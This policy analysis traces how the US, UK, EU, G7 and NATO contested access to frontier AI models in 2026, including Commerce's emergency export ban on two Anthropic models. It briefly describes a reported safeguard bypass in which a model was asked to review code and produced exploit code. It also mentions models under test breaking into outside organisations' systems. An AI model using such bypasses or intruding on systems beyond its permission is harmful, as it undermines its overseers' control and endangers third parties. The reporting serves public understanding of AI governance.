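The Decoder attributes the gap mainly to Britain's technical capacity. AISI had £100 million in public funding and more than 100 technical staff, and it could pay above standard government rates to recruit from companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff and its own safety unit, but in the autumn of 2025 important leadership posts were vacant, and rigid pay scales and a months-long hiring process were driving candidates away. AISI's two years of testing Anthropic's models probably mattered as much as its budget, because Anthropic already knew what AISI would do with an unreleased model.

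The other explanation is that companies are wary of giving models to a regulator, as RUSI judged in the case of the AI Office. The Decoder considers Anthropic willing to cooperate because the company had signed the EU's code of practice. The signature is weak evidence, since signing a code commits a company to much less than handing over its most dangerous unreleased model. The Commission also gave Anthropic some reason for caution in May, when Regnier said it would use enforcement powers due in August to obtain Mythos if necessary. Anthropic eventually made its offer to ENISA, which does not enforce the AI Act. This fits the explanation, although a cybersecurity agency was also the obvious body to use a cyber defence tool.

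AISI's capacity and its record with Anthropic are a better explanation than wariness of regulators for why Britain was able to test Mythos before the announcement. Wariness can't be the full explanation, because OpenAI offered its model to the Commission itself. It also doesn't explain why the BSI, which does not supervise general-purpose models under the AI Act, got conversations but no access.

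Neither explanation accounts for Japan, whose government and banks gained access as users after a request to the US Treasury. Katayama raised the matter with Bessent in person on 12 May. From the end of April, a government that wanted to use Mythos needed Washington's agreement as well as Anthropic's. On 28 May, when Commission officials were due in San Francisco, they still had no confirmed date for a meeting with the Trump administration, according to the Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*.

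## May and June 2026: US-first review and the ban on foreign users

While European and Japanese officials were asking for access to Mythos in May 2026, the US government was arranging to see more American models before their release, at first through voluntary agreements. By mid-June, the Commerce Department was threatening Anthropic with criminal penalties if it let foreigners use its newest models without a licence.

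### CAISI's agreements of 5 May

On 5 May CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements allow it to evaluate the companies' models before and after public release and do related research. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists that CAISI convenes.

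The agreements also support testing in classified settings, where testers can use secret information. That probably makes the results harder to share with a foreign institute, even a British one.

OpenAI and Anthropic had signed their agreements in 2024. A spokesperson said these were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding), according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The new terms followed the commerce secretary's directives to CAISI and the administration's AI Action Plan. CAISI therefore had current agreements with the three main developers of closed models, plus Microsoft and xAI.

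In 2024 NIST had said its institute would work with the British one on feedback to the developers. Its May 2026 announcement did not mention Britain. Cooperation may have continued, and AISI was still testing Anthropic's next model in the weeks before its June launch. But nothing in the announcement suggests that American officials saw the new agreements as part of a joint effort.

In Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, welcomed the agreements, partly because it wanted the federal government to lead on testing. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, had only recently replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee whom officials had reportedly pushed out after four days. The day before the announcement, news outlets reported that the administration was considering going beyond voluntary testing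 with an executive order that would require companies to clear new models with the government.

### The executive order of 2 June

Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House seemed ready to sign an order in late May and had invited AI executives, but abruptly postponed it. Companies and some sympathetic officials had objected to government interference in releases. Chatham House cites reports that lobbying cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30. Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June, the day Anthropic announced the larger Glasswing intake.

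The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The agencies would use this process to set a threshold above which a model became a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models qualified after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director.

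The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a company could ask the government whether a model still in development was covered. If it was, the company could give the government access for up to 30 days before it planned to release the model to "other trusted partners". The company and the government would then jointly choose which trusted partners got the model early, aiming to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

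The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, which comes before any general release. Some accounts, including Chatham House's, instead describe this as a 30-day review before general release. Under the order, an allied bank or testing institute on the trusted list could get a covered model up to 30 days after the American government. An ally not on the list would have to wait for the public launch, and Mythos Preview had not had one.

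The order does not mention allies or foreign governments. It does not bar them from becoming trusted partners, but the beneficiaries it names are domestic. It directs the Department of Homeland Security to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate how software flaws are found and patches distributed.

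RUSI objects to the secret threshold because the government would get access before everyone else, on criteria that no outsider could see. It contrasts this with the EU AI Office, whose powers are set out publicly in Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act. The government has a fair reason to keep its hacking tests secret, since developers could train models to pass published tests and foreign attackers could learn from them. That reason does not apply to choosing trusted partners, for which the order gives no criteria beyond the general aim.

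The last clause of the order's section on frontier models bars anyone from reading that section as authorising "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had wanted to avoid a licensing regime, which he thought would favour the biggest companies. But the clause applies only to authority derived from that section. The order preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic.

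### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners for cyber defence. Anthropic said that the US government, AISI, private testers and its own staff had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

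Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then raised concerns because its researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite the safeguards. Several technology companies spoke to the White House about security, but a message from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had the most influence, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times.

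At 1:15 pm on Friday 12 June, administration officials called Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down. They cited a national security concern but did not define it. Anthropic asked for more information. At 5:21 pm it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, addressed to its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Lutnick wrote that, until further notice, Anthropic had to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's account of the letter in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered recipients such as a hospital in Manchester, a Canadian working in Chicago and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Violations could lead to criminal and civil penalties.

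Reports conflict on whether the ban also covered foreigners with green cards, who may live in the United States permanently. The New York Times said it did. But Lutnick used the term "foreign person", and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the export regulations' definition of that term excludes lawful permanent residents. The ban therefore probably did not cover them. Anthropic's public statement used the looser phrase "any foreign national", which may explain the conflicting reports.

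The accounts of Lutnick's reasons also seem to disagree, though they can both be true. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. A Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, said he had noted a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Lutnick named the kind of risk that the law required but did not explain what had created it. Anthropic had to infer from conversations with officials that the cause was a jailbreak of Fable 5.

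The order allowed Anthropic to keep serving Americans, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Checking their location would not have been enough, because the ban also covered foreigners in the United States. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling both models for all customers. It left its other models running.

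The licence clause made no exception for allied governments or their testers. AISI had helped check Fable's safeguards before the launch, but Anthropic would now have needed a licence to let AISI's British staff use the model again to study the reported flaw.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Export controls require companies to get a licence before sending sensitive goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most of the controls on civilian products that also have military uses. It sets the rules in the Export Administration Regulations, which it issues under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

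If a company shows controlled technology or source code to a Chinese engineer in its California office, US law treats that as an export to China. This is called a "deemed export", and companies normally encounter the concept when they hire foreign staff.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a particular company that it needs a licence for particular transactions. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. BIS had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

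He cited two powers, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown. One lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave that risk some factual basis. But it found no precedent for using those grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

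The larger difficulty is deciding what Anthropic was exporting. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the possibilities before the letter became public. The model's weights fit the law best, because they are the technology itself, but a customer using Fable 5 in London never receives them. A control on weights alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the problem.

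Under a second theory, the model's answers are the export. The regulations define "technology" to include information needed to develop or use controlled items. Working attack code might qualify, which could justify controls on dangerous answers, but a contract summary for a French lawyer plainly would not. Rozenshtein argued that to ban all foreign use on this ground, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers.

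Lutnick's letter instead treated access to the running model as requiring a licence. Commerce had long taken the opposite view of ordinary cloud software. BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use is not an export if the user does not receive the underlying technology or source code, and companies still relied on those opinions. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover remote use.

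Commerce's best answer may be distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. The rival can gain some of the original's ability this way through ordinary use. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of doing this. The Harvard essay responds by comparing AI models with ordinary software. With much effort, engineers can sometimes turn a finished program (object code) back into something like its source code, yet the rules do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. It is hard to see why the possibility of laborious copying should matter for an AI model when it doesn't for ordinary software.

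Rozenshtein had found the legal framework at least plausible on its face. The Harvard essay, written with access to the letter, calls the letter's legal backing "novel and uncertain", and this judgment is better supported. The letter's weakest part was its application inside the United States, because the deemed-export rule requires a "release" of technology and BIS had said that potential access alone was not a release.

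Legion LegalTech, an American corporate customer with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June, making these arguments and asking a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which removed most of what the company wanted the judge to stop.

### How the AI Diffusion Rule would have treated allies

The Biden administration had tried to control AI models differently. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 restricted the export of the weights of certain advanced models and capped sales of AI chips to many countries. It had exceptions for companies based in close allies, including Britain. The rule did not restrict use of the models themselves, so foreign customers could have kept using closed models through an API without a licence.

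BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". Mayer Brown describes the outcome more cautiously, as a policy of not enforcing the rule. Either way, when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, he had no published rule on AI models or list of exempt allies to work from.

The older rule was better on most points that matter to allies. Companies and governments could read it in advance, it applied to every developer with a qualifying model, and it treated Britain differently from China. But its control on model weights did not stop hostile users from reaching a dangerous model through a chat window. The June letter closed that gap for two models by shutting out allies as well as adversaries.

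### Britain's request for an exemption

Keir Starmer, then prime minister, asked Washington to exempt British nationals and companies from the ban, and Washington refused. The Telegraph first reported the request. The New York Post reported the refusal on 16 June, in a story reproduced in full in Awesome Capital's blog post *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026). An unnamed administration official told the Post that exempting another country, even a member of the G7, would be "completely illogical".

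The story relies entirely on unnamed officials and does not quote a formal reply to London. Publicly, the White House said only that it had "an open line of communication with our allies", according to The Jerusalem Post, while leaders at the G7 summit in France were discussing wider access for their countries. The refusal is still credible because Britain received no exemption afterwards.

The official reasoned that the United States was working with Anthropic to make the models safe for users everywhere. On that reasoning, a dangerous flaw in Fable 5 would be just as dangerous in Britain. But it would also be just as dangerous for Americans, and the order left them free to use the model. The legal ground in the letter doesn't explain the refusal either, because a risk of diversion to Chinese or Russian military intelligence is a reason to treat those countries differently from Britain.

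Another official had given an explanation that fits the refusal better. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), the official said the model had to stay locked down until the US government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. On that view, the United States would repair its defences first, and exempting Britain would have defeated the purpose. The policy is understandable, but it delays allies' own repairs for the sake of American security.

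### The partial release and the lifting of the controls

Anthropic and the government negotiated daily for two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5, without a licence, to the organisations named in an annex and to their foreign employees. The letter also let Anthropic's own foreign employees use the model again. Lutnick kept the controls on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

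Anthropic described the approved users as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. British engineers at these organisations could now use Mythos 5, but those protecting the power grid in Britain could not. The letter also weakened the claim that exemptions were illogical, because Lutnick had found a way to exempt trusted users, including foreigners, who worked for an approved employer.

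Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that the talks were also moving towards the release of Fable, according to people close to them. On the same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told the government who they were. It called this a short-term step. The export letter applied only to Anthropic, but by then American officials were influencing who received both companies' newest models.

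Lutnick withdrew the June controls altogether on 30 June, so Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export either model or to let foreigners in the United States use it. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he referred to a BIS evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. He also said the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

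The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained to recognise the method in Amazon's report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier blocks that method in more than 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. However, it also flags more harmless requests from programmers. Anthropic adds that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards too, it is hard to see what justified an emergency order.

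In a letter of 30 June seen by Reuters, Lutnick tied the lifting of the ban to promises from Anthropic, which included finding and addressing security risks proactively, according to DW. Anthropic said it would give American officials expanded early access to models that significantly advanced capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would also assign staff to work beside the government's testers, provide computing power for the testers' research, and tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks. Anthropic hoped the arrangement could become a template for global coordination, but it made these commitments only to the US government.

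Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Access to Mythos 5 remained limited even though the licence requirement had ended. Anthropic restored it to the approved American organisations and said it was still coordinating with the government on access for other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones. The European Commission, whose cybersecurity agency had lost its chance of access in June, was still asking for Mythos. Its spokesperson said on 1 July that it looked forward to "intensifying" discussions with Anthropic.

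Commerce could also withdraw access again whenever it saw fit, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). The department had lifted the controls voluntarily and so kept its claim that remote use of a model can be an export.

### The dispute over the danger

The administration's general worry was reasonable. Fable 5 was Mythos 5 with safeguards added, so anyone who broke those safeguards completely would have one of the best hacking tools in existence. Anthropic expected that somebody would eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Sacks, who had left the government but said he had spoken to many people about the order, claimed that a trusted partner had demonstrated a flaw serious enough for Fable to work as a cyber weapon. He said the administration had asked Amodei to fix it and that "Dario refused". A person briefed on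 the conversations disputed this, saying Anthropic had been happy to discuss the concerns.

The evidence for this flaw was much weaker. Anthropic said the method was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read some code and fix any flaws in it. It found several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities when Anthropic repeated the work with them. Every model Anthropic tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit.

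Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but several of the New York Times' sources also called Amazon's document misleading and said that OpenAI's model had the same capabilities. Katie Moussouris, who heads the security company Luta Security, read the research and said it did not describe a jailbreak. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. If Kimi could do the same work, barring foreigners from Fable 5 would not have kept the method from China.

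Some critics suspected that a grudge against Anthropic was behind the June order. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by labelling it a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cited the order as further proof that his department had been right to expel the company. Officials said the order was unrelated to that dispute, and one told the Financial Times that repairing the jailbreak could end the stand-off, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). The stand-off ended soon after Anthropic changed its safeguards, and OpenAI also had to limit its next release, so hostility to Anthropic cannot be the whole explanation. Hostility may still help explain why officials went from a telephone call to threatening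 criminal penalties in about four hours.

The decision also involved few people. NSA officials took no part in it, although their agency knew Mythos well and was negotiating a contract to use Anthropic's technology. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. Members of Congress had already written to Lutnick on 18 June about what Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) calls a significant new use of export powers.

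Other critics thought the order would damage American interests abroad. Dean Ball, who had advised the administration on AI, told Axios (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026) that its willingness to cut all foreign users off from the best models "arbitrarily and abruptly" made the strategy of its own AI export programme irrelevant. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament and former Meta executive, said Europe could not keep building on technology that a foreign government could switch off overnight. CEPA notes that even the most pro-technology members of the Parliament called the ban a wake-up call.

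Chatham House objects that shutting foreign safety institutes out of testing weakens the evidence and trust that governments would need in a shared crisis, such as a global financial crash caused by AI. AISI's work in the weeks before the launch supports this point, since it was one of the bodies checking the safeguards that were later disputed.

Days before the letter, Amodei had argued that the government should have the power to block a dangerous model, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards and a defined process. Such a law would give allies warning of when they might lose access to a model. The Remote Access Security Act alone would help them less, because it would strengthen the government's legal authority to cut off foreign users without promising any ally an exemption.

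## June to August 2026: who counts as a trusted partner

The June directive required both a British hospital and a Chinese spy agency to get a licence before using Anthropic's newest models. Within days, allied governments were asking Washington to replace the ban with a list of approved users. American officials began using lists that summer for both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but by the end of August they had published no rule for how an ally could get onto one.

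### The talks at Evian

G7 leaders met at Evian-les-Bains in France from 15 to 17 June. At the opening dinner, representatives of several countries suggested a "trusted partners" scheme to American officials, mainly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had signed the directive three days earlier. Reuters got this account from unnamed diplomats and did not identify the countries, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*.

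One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies. If Washington approved France as a country, French ministries, testers and banks might all qualify. If it approved individual companies, a French bank could search its own software for flaws while the French government had no access. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* cites a Financial Times list showing that organisations in France, Germany, Italy and Japan had been part of Anthropic's June expansion of Glasswing. For them, a company-based scheme would mainly have restored what Anthropic had offered two weeks earlier.

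Another diplomat expected no statement on the scheme, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*. Clubic reports that the summit ended without an agreement. In their joint statement, the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets.

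The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* describes the talks as exploratory. That fits the diplomats' accounts better than Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*, which presents "trusted partners" as a summit compromise between American restrictions and European pressure. Neither Washington nor the G7 confirmed a compromise.

The allies appealed to American self-interest, arguing that wider access would help them build stronger cyber defences against China. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, quoted in The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026), pointed out that American and European financial systems were interconnected. French President Emmanuel Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if Washington might shut it off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron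 says he expects progress on broadening access*. His argument had force, but customers who wanted the strongest closed models had few suppliers outside the United States.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the leaders over lunch that democratic governments should decide how to govern AI. "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," he said. Six of the seven governments would have found this hard to do, because the labs were in the United States.

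Macron expected progress on access within weeks, and he was partly right. Lutnick lifted the export controls on 30 June after negotiating with Anthropic, but he did not create a scheme for allies.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The White House's cyber policy office (ONCD) and the Office of Science and Technology Policy next asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of partners before any wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Altman discussed the model with Lutnick on 24 June. According to Axios' source, Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

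The source said the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's tests partly support the comparison. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting software flaws and used about a third as many output tokens. But in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack without producing a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore rated it below "Critical", the highest cyber risk level in its safety framework.

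The limited preview began on 26 June. OpenAI gave selected partners access through its API and Codex, its coding tool, while ordinary ChatGPT users had to wait. It did not name the partners in its announcement or say whether any were foreign.

Accounts also differ on who chose the partners. OpenAI wrote that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean only that it passed on their names. Axios' source described the partners as government-approved. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, says that officials approved access case by case. OpenAI's wording does not settle whether the government could reject a partner.

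Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch that day. In its announcement, the company objected that the process kept the best tools from cyber defenders and "global partners", and said it should not become the long-term default. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, argues that OpenAI's consent was not entirely free, because the company had just seen what the government did to Anthropic.

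On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI expanded the preview globally just before the public release, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) confirms that the release came on 9 July. Customers outside the initial group had waited only 13 days, whether they were in the United States or abroad. Unlike the June directive, the published terms did not single out foreigners. Nobody had to switch off a model that customers were already using.

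### Europe, the UAE and NATO in July

On 1 July, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the EU had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber while it waited for Mythos, according to Axios. But OpenAI already had a newer model, GPT-5.6, in limited preview, and Anthropic had moved on to Mythos 5.

An EU delegation was in the United States to plan a regular technology dialogue. The two sides still had to settle its scope, how often they would meet and how senior the participants would be. They expected to discuss frontier models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity. Regnier said that the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". He had reason to say so early, because a government that wants access to models can come under pressure to give up its rules in exchange. The dialogue gave the EU a place to request access but did not guarantee that it would get any.

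The EU and several of its members had just joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains. Combs (2026) reports in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* that when The National asked whether the new access restrictions contradicted that effort, the State Department replied that American technology dominance and the protection of critical technologies were compatible. The reply did not address whether joining the coalition would improve a country's access to models.

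The United Arab Emirates wanted a say in how the controls worked as well as access. Omran Sharaf, its assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, told Axios that trusted and strategic partners should be part of the process. Countries could then apply similar standards to these technologies, he said, "rather than having something that gets imposed". His proposal went further than the idea raised at Evian, where the allies had asked to get onto an American list.

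NATO leaders, whose countries already share military secrets, met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, relays a Politico report that allies were frustrated over access to American models but that the official agenda barely touched on it. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, told Politico that NATO had to adapt because AI was changing the threats it faced. She argued that if allies moved first, they could use any capability available to their adversaries.

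The leaders concentrated on other business. *The Ankara Summit* (Kacprzyk, 2026) lists mutual defence, the threat from Russia, European responsibility for defence and the arms industry among the main subjects of their declaration. Ambassadors had approved the text before the leaders met, according to RUSI's *NATO 3.0 to Emerge at Ankara Summit Amid Fragile Unity*. By then, even a determined ally would have struggled to add a dispute over Mythos. NATO also had no models to distribute, so any promise of access would have had to come from Washington and the companies.

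### Gold Eagle and the partner lists

On 14 July the White House launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that Trump had called for in his June executive order. The announcement (White House, 2026) describes a system that receives reports of flaws, ranks them by urgency, coordinates checks and sends repair information to defenders in government and industry. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of War run it with American infrastructure companies and open-source software developers. The announcement does not mention allied governments or any power to approve users of AI models.

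Three days later, CNBC reported that the administration had begun dictating which companies and other bodies could use the latest models. Its story, which ChinaTechNews republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cites two people familiar with the matter. Until then, Anthropic had chosen the members of Glasswing, and OpenAI had chosen those of Daybreak, its similar cyber-defence programme. According to CNBC, Gold Eagle would take charge of both lists. Quartz (2026), citing one person, reports that companies would need the US government's approval before bringing partners into the launch of a new model.

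A White House official denied that the government approved AI releases and told CNBC that companies took part voluntarily. The official also said that companies still decided the timing and extent of their releases, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr. The denial may be consistent with government approval of the names on a partner list, since that is separate from approving the later public release. But if companies decide the "extent" of a release, they should also decide who takes part in its first stage.

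The evidence doesn't show that the approval requirement is already in force, although The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* treats it that way. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a law firm's analysis from late July, treats the executive order's framework for access to models as separate from Gold Eagle and unaffected by its launch. No published document gives the clearinghouse a veto over Glasswing or Daybreak.

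But the government already had influence over the lists without Gold Eagle. It had objected to the April expansion of Glasswing, Lutnick had a list for Mythos 5, and the executive order provided for choosing partners jointly. Companies had good reason to think they needed the government's consent, even if no office had formal power to refuse it.

Under a Gold Eagle veto, a foreign bank would have had to seek approval from a body designed around American infrastructure. Japanese banks might have found approval easier to get than most, because the Treasury led the clearinghouse and had already handled their request for Mythos. Banks from a country without such a connection would have had no obvious way to get it.

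The new controls also carried a commercial risk. On the day of CNBC's report, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark, according to The Next Web. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, commented, "This is how you lose the AI race." One benchmark does not show that Kimi K3 could fully replace the American models, but having a stronger alternative made Macron's warning that customers would avoid American AI more credible.

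### The framework the White House kept private

Trump's order had set a deadline of 1 August for a voluntary framework on testing new models, and on 3 August a White House official said the framework had been finished on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went through the framework with representatives of more than ten companies, including Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia.

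The meeting came shortly after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models being tested had broken into other organisations' systems. Officials therefore had to consider the security of the tests as well as what customers might do with a finished model.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes parts of the framework, based on accounts from people briefed at the meeting. The framework covered closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that posed national security risks, but did not clearly define either condition. During the review of up to 30 days, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several parts of the government would take part. They encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the public release.

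Tests of late versions are more realistic because the safeguards are nearly finished, but they leave less time to fix what the testers find. If allies had to wait until the American review was over, there would be even less time.

The framework excluded open models and said it did not restrict them after release. This made practical sense because a government can't control which partners get a model that anyone can download. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) suggests that the exemption was also meant to help the United States compete with China. A powerful open model could be as dangerous as a closed one, so the exemption left a large gap in the security review. The review therefore applied to the models that allies could not test or use without permission.

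The executive order required secrecy for the cyber tests and the threshold but not for the framework, which the White House chose not to publish. One official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Outside the process, it was unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the EU declined to comment on the framework and Britain did not respond to repeated requests. This does not show whether either had seen it. American companies were puzzled too. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* called membership of the trusted-partner programme "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", but reported that outsiders did not understand how it worked.

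It is also uncertain how firmly the companies had accepted the terms. Nolan (2026) says in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that those at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. But the White House announced no agreements afterwards, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Yicai reported that participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details.

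Industry figures told Semafor that firms that had not been briefed on the framework might decline to take part because they knew too little about it. In Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, similarly told Yicai that a company could not realistically refuse to cooperate once the White House decided that its model was a security risk.

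Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, wanted a predictable process set out in law. He said a voluntary framework covering only closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a few companies. Allied governments shared that uncertainty because they depended on the same companies. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask for its criteria for evaluating models and to call for public federal rules in place of changing ad hoc instructions.

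### Graded access without published criteria

There is a good case for graded access, because a model that finds software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. Withholding it from everyone would keep it from attackers but leave defenders with unrepaired systems. A developer can instead reserve the less restricted version for known defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. OpenAI makes a similar argument for "differentiated access", saying it preserves defensive work without making the most sensitive abilities widely available. The developer can also remove a partner that misuses the model or fails to protect it, without cutting off a whole country.

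Many of the critics could accept such a system. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supports clear regulation but objected to unpredictable decisions, saying in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that it was hard to build with "a moving target". The allies at Evian were not asking Washington to give the whole world access to Mythos either.

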